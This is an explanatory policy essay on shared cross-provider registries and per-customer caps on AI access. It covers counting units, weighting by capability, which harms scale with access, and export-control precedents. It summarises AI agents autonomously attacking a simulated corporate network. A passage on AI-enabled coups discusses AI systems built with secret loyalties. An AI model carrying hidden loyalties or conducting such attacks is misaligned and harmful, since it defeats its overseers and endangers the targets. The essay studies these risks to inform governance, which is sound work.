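# Shared registries and per-customer limits on access to powerful AI

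## What a shared registry and a customer cap are

A company that sells access to artificial intelligence can limit how much any one customer uses, but only on its own service. A customer cap would limit the total access that one person or corporate group may have in a set period across all participating providers. These providers are companies that sell the use of AI models and companies that rent out the computing power to run them. A shared registry would make such a cap workable by giving several providers a common record to consult or update about the same customers.

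Suppose five providers each allow a customer 100 units of access a month. A customer with accounts at all five can get 500 units, while each provider sees at most 100. The customer's total limit is the sum of the separate limits, c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, so a sixth provider with the same limit would raise it to 600. The five providers could hold this customer to 100 units by cutting each limit to 20, but a customer who buys from only one provider would then lose four-fifths of their allowance. To limit the first customer to 100 units without reducing the second customer's allowance, someone has to add up what each customer buys from all the providers.

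AI providers routinely set limits for their own customers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, lists the limits that the large vendors published in May 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, allowed organisations in its lowest tier 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of one), and those in its fourth tier 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens a minute. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sorted its customers into six tiers, largely by how much they had paid. Many of these are limits on speed. An organisation that used 10 million input tokens a minute for a 30-day month would use 432 billion, so a rate limit also implies a monthly ceiling, though a very high one.

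Vendors use such quotas mainly to manage billing and capacity and to prevent abuse, but at least one developer also counts them as a safety measure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework, evidently from the chip maker Nvidia, that lists caps on requests and identity screening for users with "high output needs" among its controls. The evaluators gave the framework a score of zero for proof that its containment measures would suffice.

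### How providers sell access, and what each can see

A person who subscribes to a chatbot usually deals with its developer directly. The developer has the person's account, payment method and record of use on its own service, but may know little else about them. Some developers now ask for more. Anthropic began to require a government photo ID and a live selfie from some users of Claude in April 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Government ID & Live Selfie KYC Verification For Claude* (2026). The check covered only certain uses, and an outside firm, Persona Identities, collected and stored the images. Even a verified subscription can serve several people if the holder lends it out. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026), which compares providers' terms of service, counts both lending an account and passing on a session cookie or access token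 as account sharing.

Software companies more often buy through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests to a model. The provider can easily measure how much a customer uses, because it counts the tokens in each request and response, plus any the model uses to reason before it answers. It is harder to establish who the customer is. The provider knows the account holder, but Ansari distinguishes this from a full regulatory know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies a customer's identity and ownership.

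Thousands of employees may also use one account. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a financial-services company's gateway, which holds the AI vendors' credentials, forwards requests from staff and software, and records the cost of each request under the employee or application that made it. The company therefore has a record for each person, while the vendors presumably see only the company. This hardly matters for a cap on corporate groups, but a cap on individuals would need the company's own records.

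Cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI sell access to models that other companies developed. For these sales, the platform identifies the buyer, sets the quotas and keeps the logs. A customer can buy access to Claude from Anthropic, Amazon and Google, with a separate account and quota at each, so the five-provider calculation can apply even to a single developer's models. How much the developer learns about the platform's customers depends on the contract between the two companies. A registry would need a rule on whether the developer or the platform reports the sale, or it would count the same use twice.

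Resellers are businesses that buy access from a provider and sell it to their own customers. Some have the provider's permission, while others break terms that forbid redistribution. In both cases, many users may appear to the provider as one large account, and the provider cannot tell how much each user consumed unless the reseller passes on their names.

In the remaining route, the customer rents AI chips by the hour and runs its own software on them instead of using a hosted model. That software may include an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined what the owner of the chips can observe. The owner has billing information and basic technical data on how the customer uses the hardware. They judged that it could probably use these to distinguish training a large model from inference (running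 a finished one), and to estimate how much computation the customer had consumed. It could not check what data went into the training, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. A chip owner can therefore measure a customer's use in chip-hours, whereas the seller of a hosted model measures it in tokens.

### Three kinds of shared record

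Providers can pool information about customers through a shared list of banned customers or an exchange of alerts. The list identifies people and companies that a provider has expelled. Other providers check applicants against it and, if they find a match, refuse the sale or make further enquiries. Alerts describe suspicious conduct, such as a pattern of requests or a cluster of linked accounts, and each provider that receives one searches its own logs for the same conduct. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information about one problem, rivals training models on the outputs of their models. They do so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

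Each customer has a running total, which is the sum of its recorded use across participating providers in the current period. A provider compares this total with the cap to decide whether to sell to the customer.

Only a running total limits a customer who has broken no rule, because it applies the cap regardless of conduct. If the customer with 500 units has paid its bills and made no suspicious requests, it won't be on a list of banned customers and no one will have sent an alert about it, so all five providers will keep selling to it.

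The drawback of that reach is that the registry must hold records on everyone, including the many customers who will never come near the limit. Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, which argues against broad KYC duties for AI, warns that logs of what thousands of customers do with AI would become a target for thieves. A running total requires much less data, because the registry needs only the amount each customer buys and the content of the requests can stay with the provider. But a table of who buys how much AI, and perhaps from whom, would still interest competitors and foreign governments.

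### The working parts of a running total

A registry of this kind has six parts, and each depends on those before it.

1. Unit. The providers agree on what they count (tokens, money, chip-hours or computation) and over what period.
2. Identity. Each provider establishes who its customer is and, for a company, who the beneficial owner is, meaning the person who ultimately owns or controls it.
3. Matching. Somebody decides whether records at different providers refer to the same customer, a task that statisticians call record linkage. A false match joins the records of two different customers. A missed match leaves one customer with two records and two allowances.
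4. Total. The providers report use, and the operator of the registry adds it up under the matched identity.
5. Decision. Before it sells more, a provider checks that the total so far plus the new request does not exceed the cap.
6. Appeal. A customer who thinks the figure wrong can see it and contest it, and somebody has the authority to correct it.

Suppose a customer has a cap of 100 units a month and has used 40 units at provider A and 35 at provider B. The running total is 75, so if the customer then asks provider C for 30 units, C may sell only 25.

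Now suppose the operator failed to match the account at B with the other two. The total would be 40, C would sell all 30 units, and the customer would finish the month at 105 without anyone noticing. A false match, by contrast, harms the customer. If the operator added a stranger's 60 units to the correct 75, the total would be 135 and C would refuse the customer outright, even though the customer had 25 units left. In both cases the sum and the comparison with the cap are correct but the matching is wrong, so an appeal has to examine the records as well as the addition.

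### The 2023 proposal for compute providers

The idea of identity checks on large buyers of computing power came to AI policy from banking. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require compute providers, chiefly cloud companies, to run these checks. Microsoft had already called for something similar. The proposal was partly meant to close a gap in export controls. The United States restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and no US law required the cloud company to verify who was renting.

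Providers might collect information much as banks do, including a customer's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number, and the birth date, nationality, home address and ID number of its key personnel and beneficial owners. They would also ask about the general purpose of the computing power and look into anyone the customer sublet it to. They would tell the government about any customer that fitted a "high-risk" profile. Grounds for a report could include being on a US sanctions or export-control list, strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for far more computing power than developers typically used to build the leading models.

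These duties would begin at a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested the amount of computation used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models of the time, and cited an estimate that GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train. A provider already records chip-hours for billing and could convert them into a count of operations. It would set warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. At the threshold, the customer would have to complete the KYC check or lose access.

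A customer who passed the check could keep buying, so the threshold triggered scrutiny but did not cap total use. The scheme's only hard limit was that companies on the US Entity List, a register of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions, would need a licence to buy above the threshold. That limit depends on who the customer is and works much like a list of banned customers.

Egan and Heim recognized that a customer might split its purchases between providers, and suggested that providers share information to catch this. This sharing is the part of their scheme closest to a shared registry, but its purpose was to stop large buyers from avoiding the check.

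Their scheme could also tolerate rough counting, because they expected most customers to use far less than the threshold, a few to use far more, and hardly any to fall in between. A small error in the count would then seldom change the outcome. This may not be true of a cap, since their scheme covered the development of models and left out inference. Ansari observes that checks on inference would have to handle a high volume of small requests, many of them generated by software. If customers' use of finished models is spread more evenly, more customers will be close to any limit a regulator sets, and errors in counting or matching will change the outcome more often.

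Part of the idea reached US policy. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, directed the government to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models, as Heim and colleagues describe. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a stricter version, in which cloud companies would log all use under unique identities and deny unverified users computing power above a threshold, with penalties up to criminal prosecution. This version would still decide access by whether the user has been verified and approved, not by how much that user has already bought elsewhere.

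### What exists in late 2026

No publicly known registry totals customers' use across AI providers. No known law or published proposal would create one, though a pending bill or draft rule could contain such a provision without having attracted much notice. US export limits on computing power are different because they cover chip shipments.

Ansari's survey catalogued twenty mechanisms for governing AI in use. Fifteen rest on technology that at least one major vendor has in commercial service, including per-request metering, authenticated accounts, customer-level access control, and rate limits. None of the twenty adds up one customer's use across vendors. The legal thresholds in the survey, such as the European Union's 10²⁵ operations, apply to training a model and do not limit what a customer may do with it afterwards. The Cato Institute, an opponent of broad KYC duties for AI, likewise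 treats them as something that others will increasingly demand.

One commercial product does total a customer's spending across AI providers. Cloudflare, a network-services company, sells a gateway through which a business can send requests to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. According to Cloudflare's documentation, a limit set in the gateway counts spending "across all providers together" unless the business ties it to a particular provider. The total is easy to calculate because all these requests pass through the gateway. But the business sets the limit itself, to control its costs, and can raise it or send requests by another route.

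## Which harms grow with the amount of access

A cap reduces harm only if a customer who gets less access does less damage. An attacker can use extra access to spend more tokens on one target, which may raise the chance of breaking in, or to attack more targets, which multiplies the victims. Halving the cap halves the number of targets an attacker can attack but may barely weaken any single attack.

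For a cap to work, the harmful amount also has to exceed what ordinary customers need. If a criminal can do serious damage with less than a busy software company uses in a morning, a cap low enough to stop the criminal would also stop the company.

### What a larger budget buys

Some of the best measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI gives an AI agent (a model that runs tools in a loop and acts on the results) access to the network and a budget of tokens, then counts the steps it completes.

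AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Anthropic's model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, and was still making progress when the budget ran out. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that May, reported that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

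AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model tested could finish the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A limit of 10 million tokens would therefore have prevented every success on this task. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The same attack on a well-defended company might need more tokens, or might fail no matter how many were used.

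McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, with five attempts at each task. On 71 short hacking exercises, the scores of all ten models tested were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, the scores of three of five models were still rising at 100 million tokens. The later version of Mythos Preview had levelled off by that point, at a high score but short of the maximum.

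Outside hacking, the results varied widely. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, though the sample had only 12 problems and the gain differed greatly between models. Going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points on one set of software-engineering tasks, and going from 16,000 to 10 million added 0.3 points on HealthBench, which tests clinical reasoning. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. Attackers can often do this because they can usually see whether a break-in has worked.

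Even where extra tokens help, each further gain takes more of them. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems on budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but later in that range their scores rose no faster than the logarithm of the budget. If a score follows a + b·log₁₀(tokens), cutting the budget to a tenth lowers it by b, while halving the budget lowers it by only about 0.3b. A cap therefore has to cut an attacker's budget many times over to weaken a single attack much, but the number of attacks the budget allows falls in direct proportion to the cut.

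AISI's figures for cyber tasks also show that the best models can complete longer tasks when given more tokens. AISI estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which these models succeed 80 per cent of the time. It found that raising the token budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, increased that length about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14.

### Spending more on unsolved mathematics

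In September 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős* by Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised. The models had to prove or disprove each statement in a form that a computer program could check. They had one attempt per problem, with a budget of at most $300 and 72 hours of working time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none.

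Epoch AI, the research organisation that ran the test, then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems at a total cost of over $220,000, about eleven times the cost of the original run, which solved two problems for roughly $20,000.

A pricing error shows the effect of the budget. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered the original run at an older model's prices, which were about half as high. The attempts that reached the supposed $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. During that run the model disproved a third problem for $405, which a strictly enforced limit would have prevented. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded the result because it had cost more than $300.

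Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) concludes that "spending more finds more". More money helped with a few problems within the model's reach, but 172 attempts on 56 of the others solved none. Epoch AI cautions that the extra attempts followed no fixed protocol, and leaves a systematic test of budgets to future work.

### Why a business-sized cap permits a single attack

Although large for a test, the token budgets in these experiments are small for a business. At Anthropic's published fourth-tier rate of up to 10 million input tokens a minute, a customer could use 100 million tokens in ten minutes, which is the full budget for one attempt at The Last Ones. That rate permits 432 billion tokens in a month, enough for 4,320 such attempts. A cap near that level could limit how many networks a customer attacks, but the customer could still use many tokens on any one of them.

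Newer models also do more with the same number of tokens. AISI reported that Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in its set of short exercises every time, using no more than 2.5 million tokens each. Those tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. A fixed token cap would therefore permit more harm with each generation of models, even if prices didn't fall.

### Software flaws, fraud and distillation

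Automated search for software flaws grows with access in both ways, since a customer can search one program for longer or search thousands. A cap could restrict the wide search, but some serious flaws cost very little to find. In one test that AISI describes, a model found a five-step route that let an ordinary user of a computer system reach other users' work and data. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. A cap low enough to prevent this search would also prevent much routine programming.

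The harm from mass fraud grows mainly with the number of victims. Suppose a fraudster uses 50,000 tokens to deceive each person. Ten thousand conversations would take 500 million tokens, or 50 minutes at the same fourth-tier rate. Halving the fraudster's allowance would halve the number of conversations, so the harm scales with access. But a cap set for business use would interfere only with the very largest operations, because most fraudsters would run short of bank accounts, telephone numbers or people to deceive before they reached it.

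A cap is better suited to limiting distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's outputs. This usually takes a large number of queries, as in the distillation campaigns that developers reported in 2026. A running total shared across developers could also catch a company that collects moderate amounts from each, which no single developer would notice. The cap would slow the copying more than prevent it, since a company could collect its data over several periods or concentrate on the most useful answers.

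### A few answers towards a weapon

Someone trying to build a biological or chemical weapon may already have the materials and most of the method but lack one piece of information, such as how to stabilise an ingredient or why an earlier attempt failed. If a model provides it, later answers add little to the danger.

Someone who needs only ten answers of 2,000 tokens each to do harm would use 20,000 tokens, one five-thousandth of a monthly cap of 100 million. An office worker could use as many while editing a few documents. A cap low enough to stop the harmful user would cut all customers off after a few questions, and the first answer might still give that user the help they needed.

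More reasoning does help with some hard knowledge questions. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many subjects. But the fourth-tier rate allows 5 million tokens of input in half a minute. A project that used AI to search through millions of molecular designs could need far more, and a cap might slow it. Protection against a model supplying the missing step has to come from the content of the exchange or the identity of the customer: models that refuse such questions, filters that catch the answers, and checks on who may use specialist tools.

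### Replacing people in a seizure of power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack.

They argue that AI could remove an obstacle to coups, which is that plotters depend on other people. Plotters need soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and these people can refuse, leak the plan or resist. A head of state or military commander could replace them with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the armed forces later adopt. Senior people in a company or government could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and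 use it to gain power until they were strong enough to take over.

The amount of access matters most when a group wants to replace staff with AI. To do the work of 100,000 officials, it would have to run a great many copies of a model for months. If plotters had to buy access as ordinary customers, a cap could keep them from getting that much, provided the registry recognised them as one group. A cap would help less if they needed only a small AI staff to plan the coup and could persuade or threaten people into doing the rest. Secret loyalties arise when a developer builds a system, so limits on later purchases would not affect them.

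The plotters in *AI-Enabled Coups* are mostly political leaders, military commanders and company executives, who could obtain AI through government contracts or from inside the company that makes it, rather than as ordinary customers. A government that capped each customer's access would probably exempt its own armed forces, which include some of the people who could most easily use AI to stage a coup.

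Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not include a cap on each customer's access among their main recommendations. They ask developers to prohibit their models from assisting coups, audit them for secret loyalties and disclose how they use computing power. They ask governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. That last rule limits quantity, but only for military systems under one person's command. They also want several independent parties to have access to the most capable AI, so that no small group has it alone. A cap would serve that aim only if it also applied to the most powerful users.

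### Developers' own use

A registry that records sales would miss the AI that developers use themselves. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal research platform. If they had to share the fourth-tier limit, each could read about 333 tokens a minute, or one long paragraph. Anthropic can therefore probably run far more AI than a customer on its published limits can.

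Developers can also use models they have not yet released. Epoch AI notes that the most impressive AI results in mathematics have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about how they obtained them. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among over 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month, and a cap on customers would not have applied to OpenAI's own work. Without OpenAI's spending figures, nobody can tell how much of its success came from a larger budget and how much from a better model or method.

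Per-customer caps don't limit a developer's own use of its models. This removes much of the case for a cap as a safeguard against coups, because a developer's executives are among the people who might attempt one. The gap matters less for fraud or distillation, since people outside the developer usually commit those.

One reply is to treat each developer as its own customer and enter its internal use in the registry. But a single cap would not suit both developers and other customers. A cap low enough to restrict other businesses could stop a developer's research within hours, and few other customers would reach a cap high enough for that research. Developers would need a separate, much larger allowance, and somebody would have to decide what counts towards it. They use models to write code, produce training data and test whether new models are dangerous, and a limit that discouraged such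 tests would make AI less safe. Testing one model on the 71 hacking exercises alone, with five attempts per exercise and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, could take 17.75 billion tokens.

The developer would also be reporting on itself. If it rents chips from a cloud company, that company could roughly check its figures, but a developer that owns its chips has no such outside check, so an auditor would need access to the developer's systems.

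Even an accurate company total would not show who controls the agents. Thirty thousand agents working for hundreds of researchers pose a different risk from the same number working for one executive. A developer could record internal use by person and project, and report large concentrations of use to its board and a regulator. This would address the danger of a coup more directly than a company-wide cap, and would be closer to the disclosure that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose.

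### The cost to heavy users with legitimate purposes

Suppose a software firm employs 1,000 programmers, each using 10 million tokens a day. Over 20 working days the firm uses 200 billion tokens, enough for 2,000 full attempts at The Last Ones. A cap of 10 billion tokens a month would stop the firm's work after one day and still allow a criminal 100 attempts.

Security teams have a particular reason to object to per-customer limits. The writer Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that defenders must use more tokens to find a system's flaws than attackers will use to exploit them. If he is right, an equal cap could favour attackers, who need only one weakness and can break the rules to get more access.

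Other defensive work may need less access. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared AI agents on attack exercises and on a test of defensive investigation. Success at the attacks rose with spending, but higher spending did not reliably improve the investigations. A cap might therefore hinder people who investigate break-ins only slightly, while harming those who search for flaws before criminals find them.

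A hospital group's need for access would depend more on its number of patients than on the difficulty of each question. The HealthBench result suggests that doctors would lose little if the group limited the tokens spent on each answer. But the group could reach a monthly cap on its total use before the month ended, and requests for later patients would then be refused. A university would face a similar problem because it may count as one customer, although thousands of people there work independently. A single project on the scale of Epoch AI's $220,000 one could use up the access that everyone else needed.

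Larger allowances for verified institutions would reduce these drawbacks. But the registry would have to check who each customer is and why it needs the access, as a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme does, and criminals would have a reason to pose as hospitals or take over a university's account. The table shows what a cap could do about each harm while leaving room for ordinary business use.

| Harm | How it varies with quantity | What a cap could do |
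|---|---|---|
| Automated search for software flaws | The chance of success against one target rises ever more slowly with extra tokens. The number of targets rises in proportion to use. | Limit very wide searches. It would not stop a cheap search of one system, and could hold back defenders. |
| Mass fraud | Harm rises roughly with the number of conversations, until the fraudster runs short of victims or bank accounts. | Restrict only the largest operations. |
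| Distillation | The copier usually needs outputs in bulk. | Slow the copying, including when the copier buys from several developers. |
| Replacing human staff in an attempt to seize power | A large AI workforce needs a great deal of access. Secret loyalties and a small planning staff do not. | Hinder plotters who buy as ordinary customers. It would miss developers' internal use and any exempt government. |
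| Supplying a missing step towards a weapon | Harm hardly depends on quantity, because one answer may be enough. | Almost nothing. |

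## What the cap counts and where it is set

Providers have to agree on a unit before they can add up a customer's access. A good unit would be easy for every provider to record and would rise with the customer's power to do harm. Providers already bill in tokens, money and chip-hours, which are easy to record, but none of these tracks that power very closely. A customer near the cap will look for whatever kind of use counts least toward it.

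### Tokens and money

A cap in tokens could use the counts providers already keep, but tokens have no standard size. Each developer divides text in its own way, so the same document might come to 10,000 tokens at one provider and 12,000 at another. Providers would also need common rules for counting repeated input, which many discount, and the tokens a model uses to reason, which the customer may never see.

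A bigger difficulty is that a token from a weak model counts as much as one from the strongest. A customer with a monthly cap of 100 million tokens would use them all on the best model it could get, and do simpler work with an open-weight model on its own computers, where nobody counts the tokens. At AISI's figure of at most 2.5 million tokens for a day-long hacking task, this customer could complete 40 such tasks a month.

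Money is easier to compare. Every provider issues bills, and a bill can cover both hosted models and rented chips. But a bill shows what the customer paid, which may differ a lot from what the customer used. Large buyers negotiate discounts, new companies often receive free credits, and a subscriber pays the same monthly fee for ten questions or a thousand. If two customers each have a cap of $10,000 a month, the one with a 40 per cent discount can buy two-thirds more access.

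A spending cap would also push heavy users toward the cheapest seller, because lower prices would let them buy more under the cap. A provider could let them buy even more by bundling AI with other services and assigning most of the price to the other services. The registry could prevent much of this by valuing all use at published prices, whatever the customer paid. It would then need the correct prices, which even Epoch AI did not have when it metered GPT-6 Astra.

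### Computing operations and chips

Lawmakers who set thresholds for training models usually count computing operations, the individual steps of arithmetic that chips perform. The same unit can measure the use of a finished model. By a common approximation, a model performs two operations for each parameter it uses on each token, so the total is:

C ≈ 2 × N × T

Here N is the number of parameters the model uses per token and T is the number of tokens. If N is 100 billion, a full 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, would take 2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A customer could make 500,000 such attempts before reaching the European Union's 10²⁵ threshold for training, so a cap on use would have to be far lower.

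Most large developers don't publish N for their closed models, so the registry would have to accept the developer's figure or send an auditor to check it. For rented chips, the cloud company can convert chip-hours into operations, so the unit can cover both kinds of access. But it favours efficient models. If a small model hacks as well as one ten times its size, a customer who switches to the small one can do ten times as much hacking under the same cap.

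A cloud company knows exactly how many chips each customer rents, but a cap on that number would treat old and new chips alike, and customers would move to the newest. US export rules deal with this difference by rating every chip by its total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives TPP as twice the peak rate at which the chip multiplies and adds, times the number of bits in each operation. The rate is doubled because multiplying and adding count as two operations. Nvidia's rating for its H100 chip, about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, already counts both, so the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The newer B300 has a TPP of 54,000, or 3.4 times the H100's.

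TPP measures a chip's peak processing speed, but how fast a finished model runs often depends more on how quickly the chip can read its memory. Nvidia's H20, designed to meet earlier US limits on sales to China, has about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but faster memory. A customer who only wanted to run models would rent chips like the H20 under a TPP cap.

TPP also measures speed without counting how long the chips are used. A customer who rents 100 H100s for a day has the same TPP as one who rents them for a year. A monthly cap would have to be set in TPP multiplied by hours, much as electricity use is measured in kilowatt-hours.

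Chips are a poor unit for hosted models because a provider serves many customers on the same chips and would have to work out each customer's share of the chip time. Customers could avoid a cap that counted only rented chips by using hosted models, and one that counted only tokens by renting chips to run an open-weight model.

### Agent-hours

A cap could instead count agent-hours, the hours AI agents work for a customer. This unit would suit a cap motivated by the concern that a small group might replace its staff with AI, because agent-hours can be compared directly with hours of human labour. A full-time employee works about 160 hours a month, so a monthly cap of 10,000 agent-hours would allow a customer roughly the working time of 60 full-time employees.

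But a provider can count agents only if it runs them. Customers who buy access through an API usually run the agent software on their own computers, so the provider sees a stream of requests and cannot easily tell whether one agent or fifty sent them. Providers would also have to decide whether an agent is working while it waits for a test to finish, and whether an agent that starts ten helpers counts as one or eleven.

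Agent-hours also differ in value, because an agent with a faster or more capable model gets more done in an hour. Customers near the cap would therefore run fewer agents and give each one the best model and more work. Agent-hours would be easy for a legislator to understand but probably the hardest of these units to check.

### Weighting use by capability

The registry could allow for differences between models by giving each one a weight. A customer's weighted total, U, is the sum over all models of the weight times the quantity:

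U = Σ (wₘ × qₘ)

Here wₘ is the weight of model m, and qₘ is how much of that model the customer used, whichever provider sold it.

Suppose a leading model has a weight of 1, a mid-sized model 0.2 and a small model 0.02, and the cap is 100 million weighted tokens a month. A customer uses 40 million tokens of the leading model at provider A, 100 million of the mid-sized one at provider B and 500 million of the small one at provider C. The total is:

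U = (1 × 40) + (0.2 × 100) + (0.02 × 500) = 40 + 20 + 10 = 70 million

An unweighted count would have been 640 million tokens, most of them from the small model, which has the lowest weight. The customer has 30 million weighted tokens left, enough for 30 million tokens of the leading model, 150 million of the mid-sized one or 1.5 billion of the small one.

How well the cap works depends on how accurate the weights are. Suppose the mid-sized model has a weight of 0.2 but actually does half as much hacking per token as the leading one. The customer could use the whole cap on 500 million tokens of the mid-sized model and do as much hacking as with 250 million tokens of the leading one, which is two and a half times what the cap's designers intended. Customers who want to get the most out of their allowance will look for the model that does the most useful work per unit of weight, and they may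 find it before the registry does.

A single weight per model will be wrong for some tasks, since a model may be excellent at mathematics but poor at deceiving people. The registry could keep a separate total for each kind of harm, with its own weights, but this would require more testing and give each customer several caps to track. The right weight also depends on how people use a model. Extra tokens help far more with hacking than with clinical questions, so a test with a small token budget could give a model too low a weight for hacking.

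Developers would have a reason to argue for low weights, because a lower weight lets every customer buy more. An independent body, perhaps one like AISI, would therefore have to test each model and retest it when users found better ways to direct it. A new model could carry the highest existing weight until its test results were ready. The registry could also give the weakest models a weight of zero and keep no record of their use.

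Rented chips fit this scheme less well. The registry could convert chip-hours into weighted tokens, but the conversion depends on which model the customer runs, and the owner of the chips may not know. The registry would probably have to assume that the customer runs the strongest open-weight model available, which would overstate the AI use of a laboratory that rents chips to forecast the weather.

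### How a fixed cap loosens

AI prices fall so quickly that a cap set in money would soon restrict customers much less. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group, estimated in November 2025 that the price of a given level of benchmark performance was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, after one year a cap of $10,000 a month would buy what had cost $50,000 to $100,000 at the start, and after two years it would buy what had cost $250,000 to $1 million. To hold access steady, the registry would have to lower the cap by about 13 to 17 per cent every month.

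In March 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that prices were falling much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level of performance, with a median of 50. The estimates probably differ largely because Epoch AI compared prices per token, while Gundlach and colleagues compared the cost of running a whole benchmark, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Newer models often use more tokens because they reason at length before they answer. If a new model costs a fiftieth as much per token but uses five times as many tokens on each question, the price of an answer falls only tenfold. A customer with a money cap has to pay for the whole answer, so Gundlach and colleagues' range of 5 to 10 is the better guide here.

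Both estimates hold performance constant. The newest models can cost more per token than older ones, as GPT-6 Astra did, so the same budget may buy fewer tokens from the best model but far more output at the level of last year's best model.

Caps set in other units, including tokens, also loosen, though usually more slowly. Cheaper chips don't affect a cap on computing operations, but it loosens as algorithms improve, which Gundlach and colleagues estimated happens by a factor of about 3 a year.

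A cap on weighted tokens allows the same amount of work over time only if the weights stay on a fixed scale. Suppose this year's leading model has a weight of 1 and next year's does three times as much work per token. On a fixed scale, next year's model has a weight of 3, so a cap of 100 million allows about 33 million of its tokens. If the registry instead resets the scale so that the newest model always has a weight of 1, the customer can use 100 million tokens, which triples the work allowed even though no one voted to raise the cap.

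The registry may have reason to let access grow over time. Defenders repair the flaws that earlier models found, so the same capability may do less harm a year later. Ordinary customers also find new uses for AI as it gets cheaper, so more of them would reach a fixed cap. The registry could base the initial cap on actual use, for example at a level that only one business customer in a thousand reaches, and then assess what an attacker could do below it. It would have to repeat both steps at least once a year.

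### The AI Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance

The nearest legal precedents for a cap measured in computing power are in US export controls. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs these controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and small quantities.

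The exception for small quantities worked much like a customer cap. One recipient could receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million in a calendar year, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The exception allowed any number of shipments within that limit. The White House described the allowance as roughly 1,700 advanced chips, which matches the limit if each chip has the H100's TPP rating.

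The allowance belonged to the recipient, so purchases from different exporters counted towards the same total. An exporter could check its own shipments, but only the recipient could be sure of its total purchases. Without a shared record, exporters would have had to rely on the recipient's word, and a dishonest recipient could have told each one it had bought nothing elsewhere.

The allowance also reset every January, so a recipient could have bought 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 a few weeks later. Because chips last for years, a company that used its full allowance three years running would have owned about 5,100. A limit on yearly purchases therefore lets computing power build up, unlike a limit on access at any one time.

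The rule also set limits for whole countries. Most countries that were neither close allies nor under an arms embargo had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That is about 50,000 H100s. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed warned in *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) that importers in these countries were now racing for a shared quota. A per-customer cap avoids this because one customer's purchases do not reduce another's allowance.

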